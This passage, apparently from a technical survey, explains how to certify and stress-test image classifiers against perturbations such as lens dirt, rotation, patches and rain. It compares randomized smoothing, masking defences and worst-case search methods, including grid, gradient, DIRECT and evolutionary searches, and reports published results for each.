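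They certified 23 per cent of ImageNet test images, using a base classifier that was right on only 32 per cent of clean ones. Finding the largest error over all angles took too much computation for images of this size, so they used the largest error among ten random angles, and the guarantee formally holds only against random rotations. Half of the certified angles were below about 16 degrees and three quarters were below about 26, which means that few images were certified for the full 30 degrees.

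TSS handles rotation differently. It turns the clean image to a series of angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ and takes a vote over pixel noise at each one. If $p_i$ is the lower bound on the share of correct votes at angle $\theta_i$, the whole range is safe provided that

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\min_i\;\lVert T(x,\theta)-T(x,\theta_i)\rVert_2\;<\;\sigma\,\min_i\Phi^{-1}(p_i).$$

The left side is the largest distance between any rotated image and its nearest neighbour in the series. The program bounds it by measuring the distance at many angles between those in the series and using a Lipschitz constant to bound how much it can change between measurements, as DeepG does for pixel values. The extra angles need no votes, which saves most of the computation. Unlike the earlier ImageNet result, this one holds for every angle in the range.

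The table shows percentages for 500 ImageNet images. The last column gives the results for an ordinary network under the most harmful parameter values that a search found. This network classified 74.4 per cent of the clean images correctly.

| Perturbation | Resolvable | TSS, certified | TSS, clean images | Ordinary network, after search |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness, ±40% | Yes | 70.0 | 72.2 | 18.4 |
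| Blur, squared width up to 36 | Yes | 51.6 | 59.2 | 8.2 |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | Yes | 50.0 | 72.6 | 46.2 |
| Rotation, ±30° | No | 30.4 | 46.2 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | No | 26.4 | 50.8 | 49.8 |

For brightness and blur, the smoothed classifier is clearly better. For rotation and scaling, the pixel noise reduces accuracy so much that the benefit is doubtful. After the same search, the smoothed classifier was right on 37.8 per cent of rotated images, hardly more than the ordinary network, and on 36.4 per cent of rescaled images, clearly fewer than the ordinary network. Only the smoothed classifier has proofs, which cover most of these images, but they do not make up for the lost accuracy if the search comes close to the true worst case.

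The amount of noise needs tuning. For rotation, a standard deviation of 0.25 gave 9.8 per cent certified and 55.6 per cent correct on clean images. A standard deviation of 0.5 gave the figures in the table, and raising it to 1 lowered both from those figures, to 20.0 per cent certified and 32.2 per cent correct. The computation took between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image.

On small images, TSS can be compared with DeepG, which uses linear pixel bounds. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, TSS certified 70.6 per cent of all test images and DeepG 62.5 per cent. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, TSS certified 63.6 per cent and DeepG 10.6 per cent. The two methods certify different classifiers, so these figures compare each method together with its classifier.

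In *General Lipschitz* (2024), Korzh, Pautov and colleagues made combined perturbations simpler to handle. TSS needs a separate mathematical derivation for each combination, whereas their program calculates numerically how fast the vote can change as the parameters move away from zero. On ImageNet, they certified 46 per cent of images for brightness changes of up to 0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels, compared with the 2 per cent they measured for TSS. For moderate contrast changes combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels, they certified only 9 per cent, because the combined noise often left the correct class with less than half the votes. The numerical calculation also introduces an approximation error, which a strict proof would have to bound. The method covers only resolvable perturbations, so it does not improve on the figure of 30.4 per cent for rotation.

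### Is a lens spot resolvable?

None of these studies covers the lens spot, but the definition applies to it directly. The derivation below starts from the spot equation and includes no experimental results.

Start with a film of dirt that covers the whole lens evenly. As with overlapping spots, two films of opacity 0.3 and the same colour let 0.49 of the original picture through, so they look exactly like one film of opacity 0.51. The quantity that adds is the thickness

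$$t=-\ln(1-a),$$

which is 0.357 for one film and 0.713 for both. Opacity is therefore resolvable for a film, and also for a disc with a sharp rim at a fixed place. If the brightness of the dirt varies too, two layers still combine into one, but the parameters no longer simply add.

For the soft spot, this is only approximately true. Where the opacity has fallen to half its maximum, a spot of opacity 0.3 has 0.15. Applying it twice gives $1-0.85^2=0.2775$, but a single spot of maximum opacity 0.51 has 0.255 there. The mismatch disappears if the thickness, instead of the opacity, fades towards the rim:

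$$\alpha_{ij}=1-\exp(-t\,k_{ij}),$$

with the same fixed profile $k_{ij}$ as before. At a maximum opacity of 0.5, the new spot differs from the old one by at most 0.043 in opacity at any pixel. An evaluator who adopts it has to fit it to photographs again.

Thickness can't be negative, so Gaussian noise does not suit it. Blur has the same restriction, and Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified the largest ranges for it with exponential noise. Suppose each picture in the vote gets a film whose thickness is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5, so that half of the films have an opacity below 0.29. Real dirt of thickness $t$ adds $t$ to the total thickness in every picture. Any given total thickness above $t$ becomes $e^{2t}$ times as likely as it was in the vote on the clean image. The share of wrong votes, at most $1-p$ on the clean image, can grow by no more than this factor.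 At opacity 0.5, the factor is 4, and the majority stays right if $4(1-p)<0.5$. A correct vote of more than 87.5 per cent on the clean image therefore certifies every film up to opacity 0.5.

Position and radius are not resolvable. Adding a second spot does not move or resize the first, so an image with spots in the left and right corners cannot be produced by adding a single spot. Shifting the whole image is different because a second shift moves everything the first one moved.

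TSS's method for rotation still applies, since the picture changes continuously as the spot moves. Moving a soft black spot with radius 40 and opacity 0.5 by one pixel on a white colour picture changes the picture by a distance of about 1.1. Moving the spot to the nearest whole-pixel centre therefore changes the picture by at most about 0.77, which is within the radius of 0.99 from the stop-sign example. One vote at each whole-pixel centre would cover all positions if every vote were as clear as in that example. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 50 million runs of the network at 1,000 copies per vote. Also varying the spot's radius in steps of one pixel and its opacity in steps of 0.01 would multiply the number of runs by about 2,000, and these steps would still be too coarse for the same radius of 0.99, so the method is impractical when all four parameters vary.

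### What the deployed system can compute

The certificate for a sharp-edged disc has a practical flaw because its vote requires adding random extra dirt exactly on top of the real dirt. An evaluator can do this because the evaluator chose where to draw the spot, but on a car the position of the dirt is unknown. The certificate does not apply to a vote taken with the extra dirt anywhere else. The film over the whole lens avoids this problem because it has no position.

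A certificate computed from the clean image may rely on a vote that the deployed system can't take, because that system has only the disturbed image. The evaluator has to check for this. Fischer and colleagues raised this objection to an early version of TSS, which needed the clean image to evaluate its classifier. In the published version, the vote for rotation adds pixel noise to the image the system receives, so a deployed system can take it.

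A more ambitious aim is to issue the certificate while the system is running. Fischer and colleagues distinguish a guarantee computed in advance on test images, which describes performance on similar images, from one computed for each image as it arrives. The second kind is easy for pixel noise. If the arriving image has a certified radius of 0.99 and the noise moved it by less than that, the clean image lies within the radius and gets the same label.

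Rotation is harder because rotating the image back does not restore the original pixels. Fischer and colleagues therefore computed an interval for each pixel containing every value it could have had in the original image. They tested this on handwritten digits under harmful rotations of up to 10 degrees. The smoothed classifier was right on 98 per cent of the rotated digits, and for 76 per cent of these they could prove that the original would have received the same answer. This took about 46 seconds per digit. They did not obtain comparable results on larger images, where the intervals become too wide.

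The two guarantees can differ greatly, as they do for the film. A dirty image cannot be used to find out how the classifier votes on films thinner than the one already present. If the votes on the dirty image are right with probability $p'$, the guaranteed probability for the clean image is only $e^{-2t}p'$. At opacity 0.5, this is a quarter of $p'$, which is always less than a majority, so the noise that easily certified the film in advance cannot certify it on the road. Noise with a mean thickness of 2 could certify it if $p'$ is above 0.71, but half of the pictures in that vote would be more than 75 per cent opaque.

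### Noise shaped by similar images

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of images to determine which changes are natural, instead of specifying a perturbation explicitly. For each test image, the method finds the 500 most similar training images and calculates the directions in which they differ from each other and how much they vary in each direction. It then adds more noise in directions with more variation and none in directions with no variation. Rescaling each direction by its variation makes the noise the same in all of them, so the formula $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ applies. In the original coordinates, the certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions with more variation.

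They tested a network that detects smiles on 100 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. At $\sigma=0.5$, they certified 92 per cent of the images with the shaped noise, compared with 45 per cent with ordinary pixel noise. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the same $\sigma$ produces very different amounts of noise. Ordinary noise moved the pictures by an average distance of 194, and the shaped noise by 30. Under the ordinary noise, the network answered "no smile" almost regardless of the picture, so the 45 per cent mostly reflects how many faces were not smiling.

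Niazi and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, giving the other kinds of noise the same average size as the shaped noise. The table shows the percentage of images certified.

| Noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal in all pixels, original size | 45 | 45 |
| Equal in all pixels, matched size | 80 | 47 |
| Equal in all directions of the neighbours, matched size | 89 | 82 |
| Shaped by the neighbours' variation | 91 | 86 |

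At $\sigma=0.5$, matching the size removes three quarters of the gap. At $\sigma=1$, restricting to the neighbours' directions makes a large difference, while the exact shape within those directions adds only four certified images per hundred. These figures count an image as certified however small its certified region is. With 100 votes per image, the certified radius in the rescaled directions can't exceed $1.5\sigma$.

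The guarantee also has the runtime problem. The program calculates the noise shape from the clean image and keeps it fixed while the image moves within the ellipsoid. A deployed system receives only the perturbed image, so it gets a different noise shape from that image's neighbours, and the theorem does not cover the resulting vote.

A one-dimensional example shows that the answer can change. Suppose the base classifier labels inputs between −2 and 2 "smile" and all others "no smile". At the clean input 0, noise with standard deviation 1 gives "smile" 95.4 per cent of the votes and a radius of 1.69. At the disturbed input 1.5, the same noise gives "smile" 69 per cent. But if the neighbours of 1.5 vary more and the system uses a standard deviation of 4 there, "smile" gets only 36 per cent and the answer changes to "no smile".

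Niazi and colleagues cite Súkeník and colleagues, who showed that noise that depends on the input can make certificates unsound unless it changes slowly with the input. Their own additional theorems show that the ellipsoid approaches an ideal shape as the number of neighbours grows, but this does not establish that the certificates are sound. To guarantee soundness, they would have to bound how much the noise shape can differ between the clean and the perturbed image, or use one shape for all images.

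The region is also wrong for the lens spot. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but the differences between 500 neighbours span at most 499 directions. The ellipsoid therefore contains a face behind a dirty lens only if the differences between other people's faces happen to add up to the spot.

### Covering a patch with masks

If a disturbance is confined to a small patch of the picture, a classifier can hide that patch. PatchCleanser, a defence that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, does this without knowing where the patch is. It uses a set of masks, each covering a square of the picture with a uniform colour, and at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it lies. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough for any patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels.

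The classifier first applies each mask separately, which gives 36 answers. If they all agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, for each mask whose answer differs from the majority, it adds every other mask, one at a time. If all these doubly masked pictures give the same differing answer, the classifier returns it. If no differing answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

To certify an image, the evaluator checks that the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 pictures in all. The proof relies on the mask that covers the patch, because the disturbed picture under this mask is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so the network classifies it correctly. If the answers under all the first masks agree, they must agree on the correct class. If the answer under another mask is wrong and in the minority,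 adding the covering mask changes it to the correct class, so the classifier rejects the wrong answer. If the answer under the covering mask is in the minority, it stays the same under every second mask and the classifier returns it. In the remaining case, the correct class is already the majority answer.

The proof covers every patch position and does not depend on what the patch contains, so it holds for mud, a printed sticker or a water drop of any colour or opacity. There is no sampling error, and the deployed system can follow the whole procedure using only the disturbed picture. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1 per cent of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture, with 83.9 per cent accuracy on clean images. A later system, PatchCURE, saves computation by applying the masks to the output of the network's early layers, so these layers run only once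 per picture.

The masks have to leave enough of the object visible. Two masks of 64 by 64 pixels hide up to 16 per cent of the picture. This matters little for a sign that fills the frame, but the masks can completely hide a distant sign. With two separate spots, the classifier has to start from pairs of masks, and the evaluator has to check every combination of up to four masks. This raises the number of masked pictures to check from 666 to 66,711, and the masks can hide up to a third of the picture.

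Soft edges cause more trouble, because the proof requires the picture outside the mask to be unchanged. If the program rounds pixels to 256 levels, a soft black spot of opacity 0.5 has no effect beyond 2.4 times its radius, where the change is less than half a level. A spot with a radius of 6 pixels fits into a 32-pixel patch, so the certificate covers it. A spot with a radius of 40 pixels needs a patch 189 pixels wide, about 70 per cent of the picture, and the masks would have to be larger still. Li, Schmidt and Kolter's camera produced a spot of that size from a printed dot 0.64 mm in radius, so the masks are better suited to a sticker on the sign than to dirt on the lens.

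## Searching for the worst case

When a proof is out of reach, an evaluator can still search the parameter range for failures. The program draws the disturbed image for many parameter values, runs the classifier on each version and keeps the lowest margin. If it tests the values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, and $m(x,\theta)$ is the margin on the disturbed image, then

$$m^*(x)\;\le\;\hat m(x)=\min_{i=1,\dots,k}m(x,\theta_i).$$

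The lowest margin found is an upper bound on the worst-case margin. A perturbation with a margin of zero or below is a counterexample, but if the lowest margin found is positive, the image remains unresolved.

Searching on every image in a test set gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If it finds failures on 300 of 1,000 images, robust accuracy is at most 70 per cent, however crude the search was. The evaluator can also pool the results of several methods, because a counterexample is valid whichever method found it.

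If the search ran on a simplified copy of the system, such as one that does not round pixel values, the evaluator has to confirm each failure on the real system.

### Grids and random samples

A grid search tests every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. It suits perturbations with up to about three parameters. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used one to search rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height. Their grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts has 775 points. The lens spot has four parameters, so testing 30 values of each would take 810,000 runs of the classifier per image, and the tested positions would still be almost 8 pixels apart in an image 224 pixels wide.

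Random sampling draws each parameter independently from its range. If the classifier fails in a share $q$ of the parameter space, $k$ samples all miss that region with probability $(1-q)^k$. For a region that spans a tenth of each of four ranges, 10,000 samples have a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and 30,000 have a 95 per cent chance. If the region spans only a twentieth of each range, a 95 per cent chance requires about 480,000 samples.

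With the same number of runs, random samples can find failures that a grid misses. A grid with ten values for each of four parameters contains 10,000 points but only ten different opacities. If the classifier fails at every position and radius within a narrow band of opacities between two of those ten, the grid misses the band. If the band covers 2 per cent of the opacity range, about 200 of 10,000 random samples fall in it.

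Knowledge of the classifier can guide the sampling. In *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) searched for harmful positions of simulated raindrops on a lens. They used Grad-CAM to highlight the image regions that most influence a network's output, and sampled positions only in those regions. This finds failures sooner if the highlighted regions are the vulnerable ones. However, it does not test drops elsewhere, so an evaluator should reserve some samples for the whole range.

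### Why gradients mislead

Gradient search calculates how the margin changes with each parameter, takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. It is the standard tool for perturbations that change each pixel separately, which have far too many parameters for a grid. It reliably finds nearly worst-case images there, as Engstrom and colleagues note, but it often fails when the perturbation has only a few physical parameters.

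The small network from the opacity example shows one reason. Its margin is 1 at every opacity from 0 to 0.2 and negative between 0.45 and 0.55. A gradient search that starts at opacity 0.1 finds a slope of zero and never moves. From any start above 0.2, a search with small enough steps reaches the negative margin. If the starting point is random between 0 and 0.7, one search has a 29 per cent chance of failing, and five independent searches have a 0.2 per cent chance of all failing. Restarts help, but less so when the flat part fills most of the range.

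A spot's position often produces such flat parts. Suppose a soft spot with a radius of 10 pixels and an opacity of 0.5 lies 40 pixels from the edge of a stop sign. It changes the sign's nearest pixel by less than a ten-millionth of full brightness, so the slope depends almost entirely on how the classifier responds to a darker background. Following that slope may move the spot away from the sign.

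The margin can also have many local minima, where every small step raises it. A gradient search stops at the nearest one, even if the margin is lower elsewhere. For instance, as a spot moves across the number on a speed limit sign, the margin may dip each time the spot covers part of a digit.

Engstrom and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary networks for three image datasets. The gradient search took 200 steps from a random start. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly after each search.

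| Search | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (clean images) | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random turn and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random turns and shifts | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 points | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy less than a single random transformation did. Ten random trials did much better than the gradient search on all three datasets with a twentieth as many runs of the classifier, although restarts would have improved the gradient search. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss against angle and shift and found many poor local optima and, for the digit images, large flat areas. The ImageNet network failed at scattered groups of angles, separated by angles at which it classified correctly.

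These networks are old, but later work also found that gradient search misses errors that grid search finds. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified 88.8 per cent of images correctly under the worst perturbations found by gradient search, but 64.3 per cent under the worst found by grid search. The network was trained against the same kind of gradient search, which may explain part of the gap.

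Gradients are still useful for refining a result. Once a grid or random search has found parameter values that lower the margin, a few gradient steps can move them to the nearby local minimum.

### One dot at a time

With several spots, it becomes impossible to search even a coarse grid exhaustively. Li and colleagues searched for stickers with six dots. Each dot could have one of ten colours and one of 45 by 45 positions, spaced 5 pixels apart, which gives 20,250 choices per dot and about $7\times10^{25}$ combinations for six.

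The program therefore uses a greedy coordinate search. It tries all 20,250 choices for one dot while the others stay fixed, keeps the most harmful choice and goes on to the next dot. One round over six dots takes 121,500 trials. The program repeats the rounds until the result stops improving, then fine-tunes the positions with gradient steps.

This method suits perturbations made of separate parts that each do some harm on their own. It can miss failures that need two changes at once. If a classifier misreads an 80 sign only when dots cover both digits, and a dot on one digit leaves the margin unchanged, the search will place the first dot correctly only by chance.

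Li and colleagues looked for one pattern of dots that would make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer on all images of a class. Their patterns reduced accuracy on street signs in simulation from 64 to 18 per cent, averaged over 50 choices of wrong answer, and the classifier gave the chosen answer on 33 per cent of images. When the chosen answer was "guitar pick", accuracy fell only to 32 per cent. An evaluator who counts every error should therefore search for patterns that cause any wrong answer, or try several chosen answers. Using the worst pattern for each image separately would lower accuracy at least as much as using a shared one, so 18 per cent is an upper bound on robust accuracy for these dots.

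They tested printed stickers separately by filming a stop sign from various angles and distances with each sticker on the camera lens, then classifying 1,000 frames per sticker. With the sticker designed to make the classifier answer "guitar pick", it was right on 194 frames and answered "guitar pick" on 605. With the sticker aimed at "envelope", it was right on 222 and answered "envelope" on 525.

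The frames of a video resemble each other, so these percentages don't estimate accuracy on street signs in general. Li and colleagues give no accuracy for the same views through a clean lens, so the size of the drop is unknown. The stickers probably caused most of the errors, because an unusual viewing angle can also mislead a classifier but would hardly produce the chosen answer in more than half of the frames.

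### Dividing the range into boxes

DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", is a search method from 1993 that needs no gradients. It tests the centre of a box of parameter values, divides the box into thirds and tests the new centres. It then repeats the division, favouring boxes with a low margin at the centre and boxes that are still large.

In the example of the network that fails between opacities 0.45 and 0.55, opacity is the only parameter, so the boxes are intervals. DIRECT starts at 0.35, the centre of the range from 0 to 0.7.

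| Iteration | New opacities tested | Margins | Intervals to divide next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0 to 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.117 and 0.583 | 1.000 and 0.133 | 0.467 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.506 and 0.661 | −0.178 and 0.444 | 0.467 to 0.544, and 0.233 to 0.467 |

After the first iteration, the three intervals have the same width, so DIRECT divides the one with the lowest margin. The second iteration finds a failure at opacity 0.506, after five runs of the classifier in all. The margin there is −0.178, close to the true minimum of −0.2 at opacity 0.5.

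A search for counterexamples can stop at this point. To look for a still lower margin, DIRECT has to compare intervals of different widths. Suppose the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of opacity. An interval with half-width $h$ and margin $c$ at its centre then cannot contain a margin below $c-Lh$. This limit is $-0.178-0.039L$ for the interval around 0.506 and $0.4-0.117L$ for the wider one around 0.35, so the narrow interval has the lower limit until $L$ exceeds 7.4. Since $L$ is unknown, DIRECT divides both. In general, it divides every box that has the lowest limit for some value of $L$, unless the possible improvement is negligible.

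When there are several parameters, DIRECT divides a box only along its longest sides and tests two new points for each of those sides. The first iteration for the four-parameter lens spot therefore takes eight new runs.

DIRECT always divides at least one of the largest boxes. The tested points therefore spread over the whole range, and DIRECT eventually finds any failing region that has some width in every parameter, though this can take many iterations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that, for $n$ parameters, DIRECT needs at most about $(L/\varepsilon)^n$ iterations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. With four parameters, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this limit by 16. DIRECT is therefore a good choice for a handful of parameters but a poor one for dozens.

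Wang and colleagues built GeoRobust on DIRECT. A graphics processor can classify a batch of images almost as quickly as a single one, so GeoRobust divides more boxes in each iteration than DIRECT would. It also stops dividing boxes below a set size, so it spends less time around a minimum it has already found.

A ResNet50 classifier was tested on ImageNet photographs with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10 per cent. It classified 74 per cent of the clean images correctly.

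| Search | Runs per image | Seconds per image | Images that survived (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GeoRobust | 1,295 | 4.5 | 46 |
| Random sampling | 8,000 | 19.1 | 49 |
| Grid | 100,000 | 251.3 | 46 |

GeoRobust matched the grid using about 1/77 as many runs, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Wang and colleagues count an image as surviving GeoRobust only if an estimate of its true minimum margin, which is lower than the lowest margin found, is positive. They may therefore exclude some images that have no counterexample. In a separate benchmark with the same transformations, a ResNet50 had no known failure on 54 per cent of images, but the estimate was positive for only 31 per cent.

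The benchmark also shows that a search can handle large networks. It covered 18 ImageNet classifiers, and the search took about ten seconds per image on the largest, a vision transformer with 300 million parameters.

### A search on a landing system

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) compares gradient search, random sampling and GeoRobust on a system for landing aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. The system fails if this position is off by more than 1,000 metres, so 1,000 metres minus the error replaces the margin.

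The tests used 100 images of landing approaches from the LARDv2 collection. In one set of tests, only the camera's roll varied, within ranges from ±2 to ±30 degrees. In another, the contrast varied too. Its narrowest range was 0.9 to 1.1 times the normal value, and its widest was 0.4 to 2.5 times.

For roll alone, gradient search did no better than random sampling, and when contrast varied as well, it did worse. GeoRobust found the most failures in every roll range, and with the widest ranges of roll and contrast it found a failure for almost every image. Another test limited the computing time, with roll of up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4. The median error found by gradient search levelled off at about 500 metres, while the median found by GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

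Theau and Ducoffe attribute the failure of gradient search to local optima. The error also jumps when the network misses the runway, because the solver then has no corners from which to calculate a position, and the two set the error to 5,000 metres. Just before the network misses the runway, the calculated position may still be accurate and nearly constant, so the jump cannot be predicted from the gradient.

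The solver may also have contributed. Gradient search needs a solver whose output has a usable gradient, so the researchers replaced the standard one. On 1,000 undisturbed images, the two solvers had similar median errors of 201 and 238 metres, which the researchers take as evidence that the replacement was not to blame. But the replacement's mean relative error was 59 per cent, compared with a median of 7 per cent, so some of its estimates were very wrong. It was thus least reliable when the detected corners were poor, and a search for failures depends on it most in those cases.

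Setting the error to 5,000 metres for a missed runway makes sense for a search, but it mixes missed runways with wrong positions. An evaluator should list the two separately, because a system that reports no position can alert the pilot, while one that reports a position a kilometre off may not. Theau and Ducoffe also describe a zone where their search found too few failures as one of guaranteed robustness, but a search alone cannot support that claim.

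### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of parameter lists. In each generation it combines and slightly alters the most harmful ones, tests the results and discards the weakest. It needs no gradients and can handle more parameters than DIRECT, but no rule makes it explore the whole range. The population may gather around one local minimum, so the evaluator should run the search several times.

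In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to three networks that find screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. Their perturbation is a soft coloured spot with seven parameters: two for position, one for radius, one for edge softness and three for colour. The spot's colour adds at most 48 of 255 brightness levels to the image, whereas dirt on a lens would blend with the image.

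The search, called PROBE, looks for small, faint spots that lower the network's confidence and shift the boxes it draws around the screws. It keeps a range of spots that balance these three goals (faintness and small size count as one) differently. For each image, PROBE and a random search each tested 20,000 spots, and Isaku and colleagues repeated every search ten times. The table shows what percentage of the resulting spots caused an error.

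| Training images of the network | PROBE | Random search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black screws only | 26.3 | 9.9 |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3 | 6.4 |
| With screw fixtures added | 10.4 | 1.5 |

PROBE is clearly better at producing harmful spots, and its harmful spots were also smaller or fainter. The figures do not show for how many images a harmful spot exists, which is what a worst-case evaluation needs. Twenty-six per cent could mean that a quarter of the images fail under every spot in the results, or that every image fails under a quarter of them. Because of the third aim, the search also keeps some spots too faint to cause errors. An evaluator with a fixed range should drop this aim and minimise the margin alone. The aim is useful for finding how much dirt it takes to cause a failure.

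Spots found on one network can be reused on another. On 25 separate test images, 30 per cent of the spots PROBE found for the second network also caused errors in the first, but only 2 per cent caused errors in the third. After retraining a classifier, an evaluator can begin by testing the old counterexamples, though a classifier that passes them may now fail on other perturbations instead.

Evolutionary search also works when the program that draws the disturbance cannot supply gradients. In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched over the brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur of rain streaks, and the positions, strengths and sizes of patches of light. They used CMA-ES, which draws sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution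 towards the most harmful sets. On 300 photographs, the search cut the accuracy of one network that matches images to text from 97 to 35 per cent.

### Recognising a weak search

High accuracy after a search can mean that the classifier is robust or that the search was poor. Several checks help to tell these apart.

One way to check a grid search is to repeat it with a larger budget. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a grid of 7,500 points instead of 775, which reduced the spacing from 2 degrees to 0.8 for rotation and from 1.5 pixels to 0.7 for translation. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 68.1 to 65.7 per cent, and that of another from 70.4 to 68.3. They considered these drops minor and kept the coarser grid, which is reasonable for comparing training methods. For a worst-case evaluation, however, the drops mean that the coarse grid missed failures on at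 least 2 per cent of the images. If accuracy is still falling when the budget runs out, the true robust accuracy is probably lower than the final figure.

Random sampling with the same computing time is another useful comparison. A guided search that finds fewer failures than random sampling is not working, as the landing study showed for gradient-based search. Even if the guided search finds more in total, the evaluator should look at the images on which only random sampling succeeded, because the guided search may have got stuck there in a flat area or a local minimum.

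Runs with different random starts should also agree. If ten runs on an image give lowest margins between 0.31 and 0.33, the search is at least consistent, although every run may have missed the same narrow failure. If the margins range from 0.05 to 0.9, each run was too short.

The overlap between two search runs on a test set gives a rough estimate of how many failing images both missed. Suppose each run finds failures on 100 images, and 80 of these are the same. Each run then found 80 per cent of the images the other found. This suggests that each finds about 80 per cent of all failing images, for a total of $100/0.8=125$. Together they found 120, so they missed about five. The number missed is probably higher, because an image with a tiny failing region is hard for both runs to catch.

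The most direct way to check a search is to plant failures. The evaluator picks a small region of the parameter range at random, changes the program so that the margin is negative there, and runs the search without giving it the location. Repeating this with regions of different sizes shows how small a failure the search can reliably find. In some regions the margin should fall abruptly at the edge, to test how well the search covers the range. In others it should fall gradually, to test whether the search can follow a slope.

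Real failures are even better test cases than planted ones, which may not resemble the failures of a trained network. For opacity alone, the exact line method gives the true minimum for a ReLU network, and a good search should come close to it. With more parameters, the evaluator can collect images for which a verifier has returned a confirmed counterexample and count how many of them the search also finds a counterexample for.

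## What follows when the search finds no failure

Suppose a search has tested the classifier on thousands of versions of an image, each with a different spot, and every answer was right, with a lowest margin of 0.5. An untested spot may still cause an error. Ruling this out requires a proven limit on how fast the margin can change as the spot changes, and tests close enough together that the margin cannot fall to zero between them. Without such a limit, random tests can still show that failing spots make up only a small share of the range.

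### A dip between the test points

A search gives the margin only at the finitely many parameter values it tests, which leaves gaps between them. For any gap, there could be a second classifier whose margin is the same at every tested value but drops below zero inside the gap. The search would produce identical results for both classifiers, even though the second is unsafe, so those results alone cannot justify a verdict of "safe" for the first.

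Jones and Martins (2020), in *The DIRECT algorithm*, turn this argument into a proof about deterministic searches. Suppose such a search finds the minimum of every continuous function, but on one function it never tests a point within a distance $\delta$ of some input. They change the function only within that distance of the input, pulling it down in a narrow V to 1 below the minimum the search found. The search then takes the same steps and returns the old minimum, which is now wrong. A search that works for every continuous function must therefore test points arbitrarily close to every input, which no finite number of tests can do. Random sampling can also miss the V.

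This argument applies to methods that only run the classifier, even if they also compute gradients at the tested points, because the second classifier can match those gradients as well. Proofs are possible because the evaluator has the classifier's weights. The exact method for opacity, for example, gets the breakpoints from the weights and then needs only a few margins.

Some trained networks do have such dips, contrary to the objection that they are too smooth. The collision-avoidance network that Sotoudeh and Thakur analysed gave unexpected advice in a band of inputs that none of their samples hit, and Yang and colleagues found extra failures on about 2 per cent of images when they refined their grid.

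### The grid certificate

A limit on the slope excludes narrow dips. Scale every parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between two lists of parameters by the largest difference in any single parameter, which mathematicians call the maximum norm. Suppose someone has proved that the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of this distance. Divide each parameter's range into $n$ equal parts and test the centre of every resulting cell. Every spot in the range then lies within $1/(2n)$ of a tested one, so if $\hat m$ is the lowest margin found,

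$$m^*(x)\;\ge\;\hat m-\frac{L}{2n}.$$

The image has a certificate if $n$ is greater than $L/(2\hat m)$. With $L=20$ and $\hat m=0.5$, $n$ must exceed 20, so 21 points per parameter are enough, and the worst-case margin is at least 0.024. The points have to be at the centres of the cells, because if the 21 points included both ends of the range, they would be 0.05 apart and the bound would be zero, which does not exclude a tie.

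The number of tests is $21^d$ for $d$ parameters. The times in the table assume 400 runs per second, roughly the speed of the grid search that Wang and colleagues ran on a ResNet50.

| Parameters | Runs of the classifier | Time per image |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 21 | 0.05 seconds |
| 3 | 9,261 | 23 seconds |
| 4 | 194,481 | 8 minutes |
| 5 | about 4.1 million | 2.8 hours |
| 24 (eight spots with three parameters each) | about $5\times10^{31}$ | about $4\times10^{21}$ years |

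If the margin is 0.5 everywhere, choosing the test points more cleverly can't reduce the number of tests by much. At a slope of 20, a dip from 0.5 to zero needs 0.025 on either side, so 20 such dips fit side by side along each parameter. Ruling them all out requires a test in each, which takes at least $20^d$ tests for $d$ parameters, or 160,000 for four.

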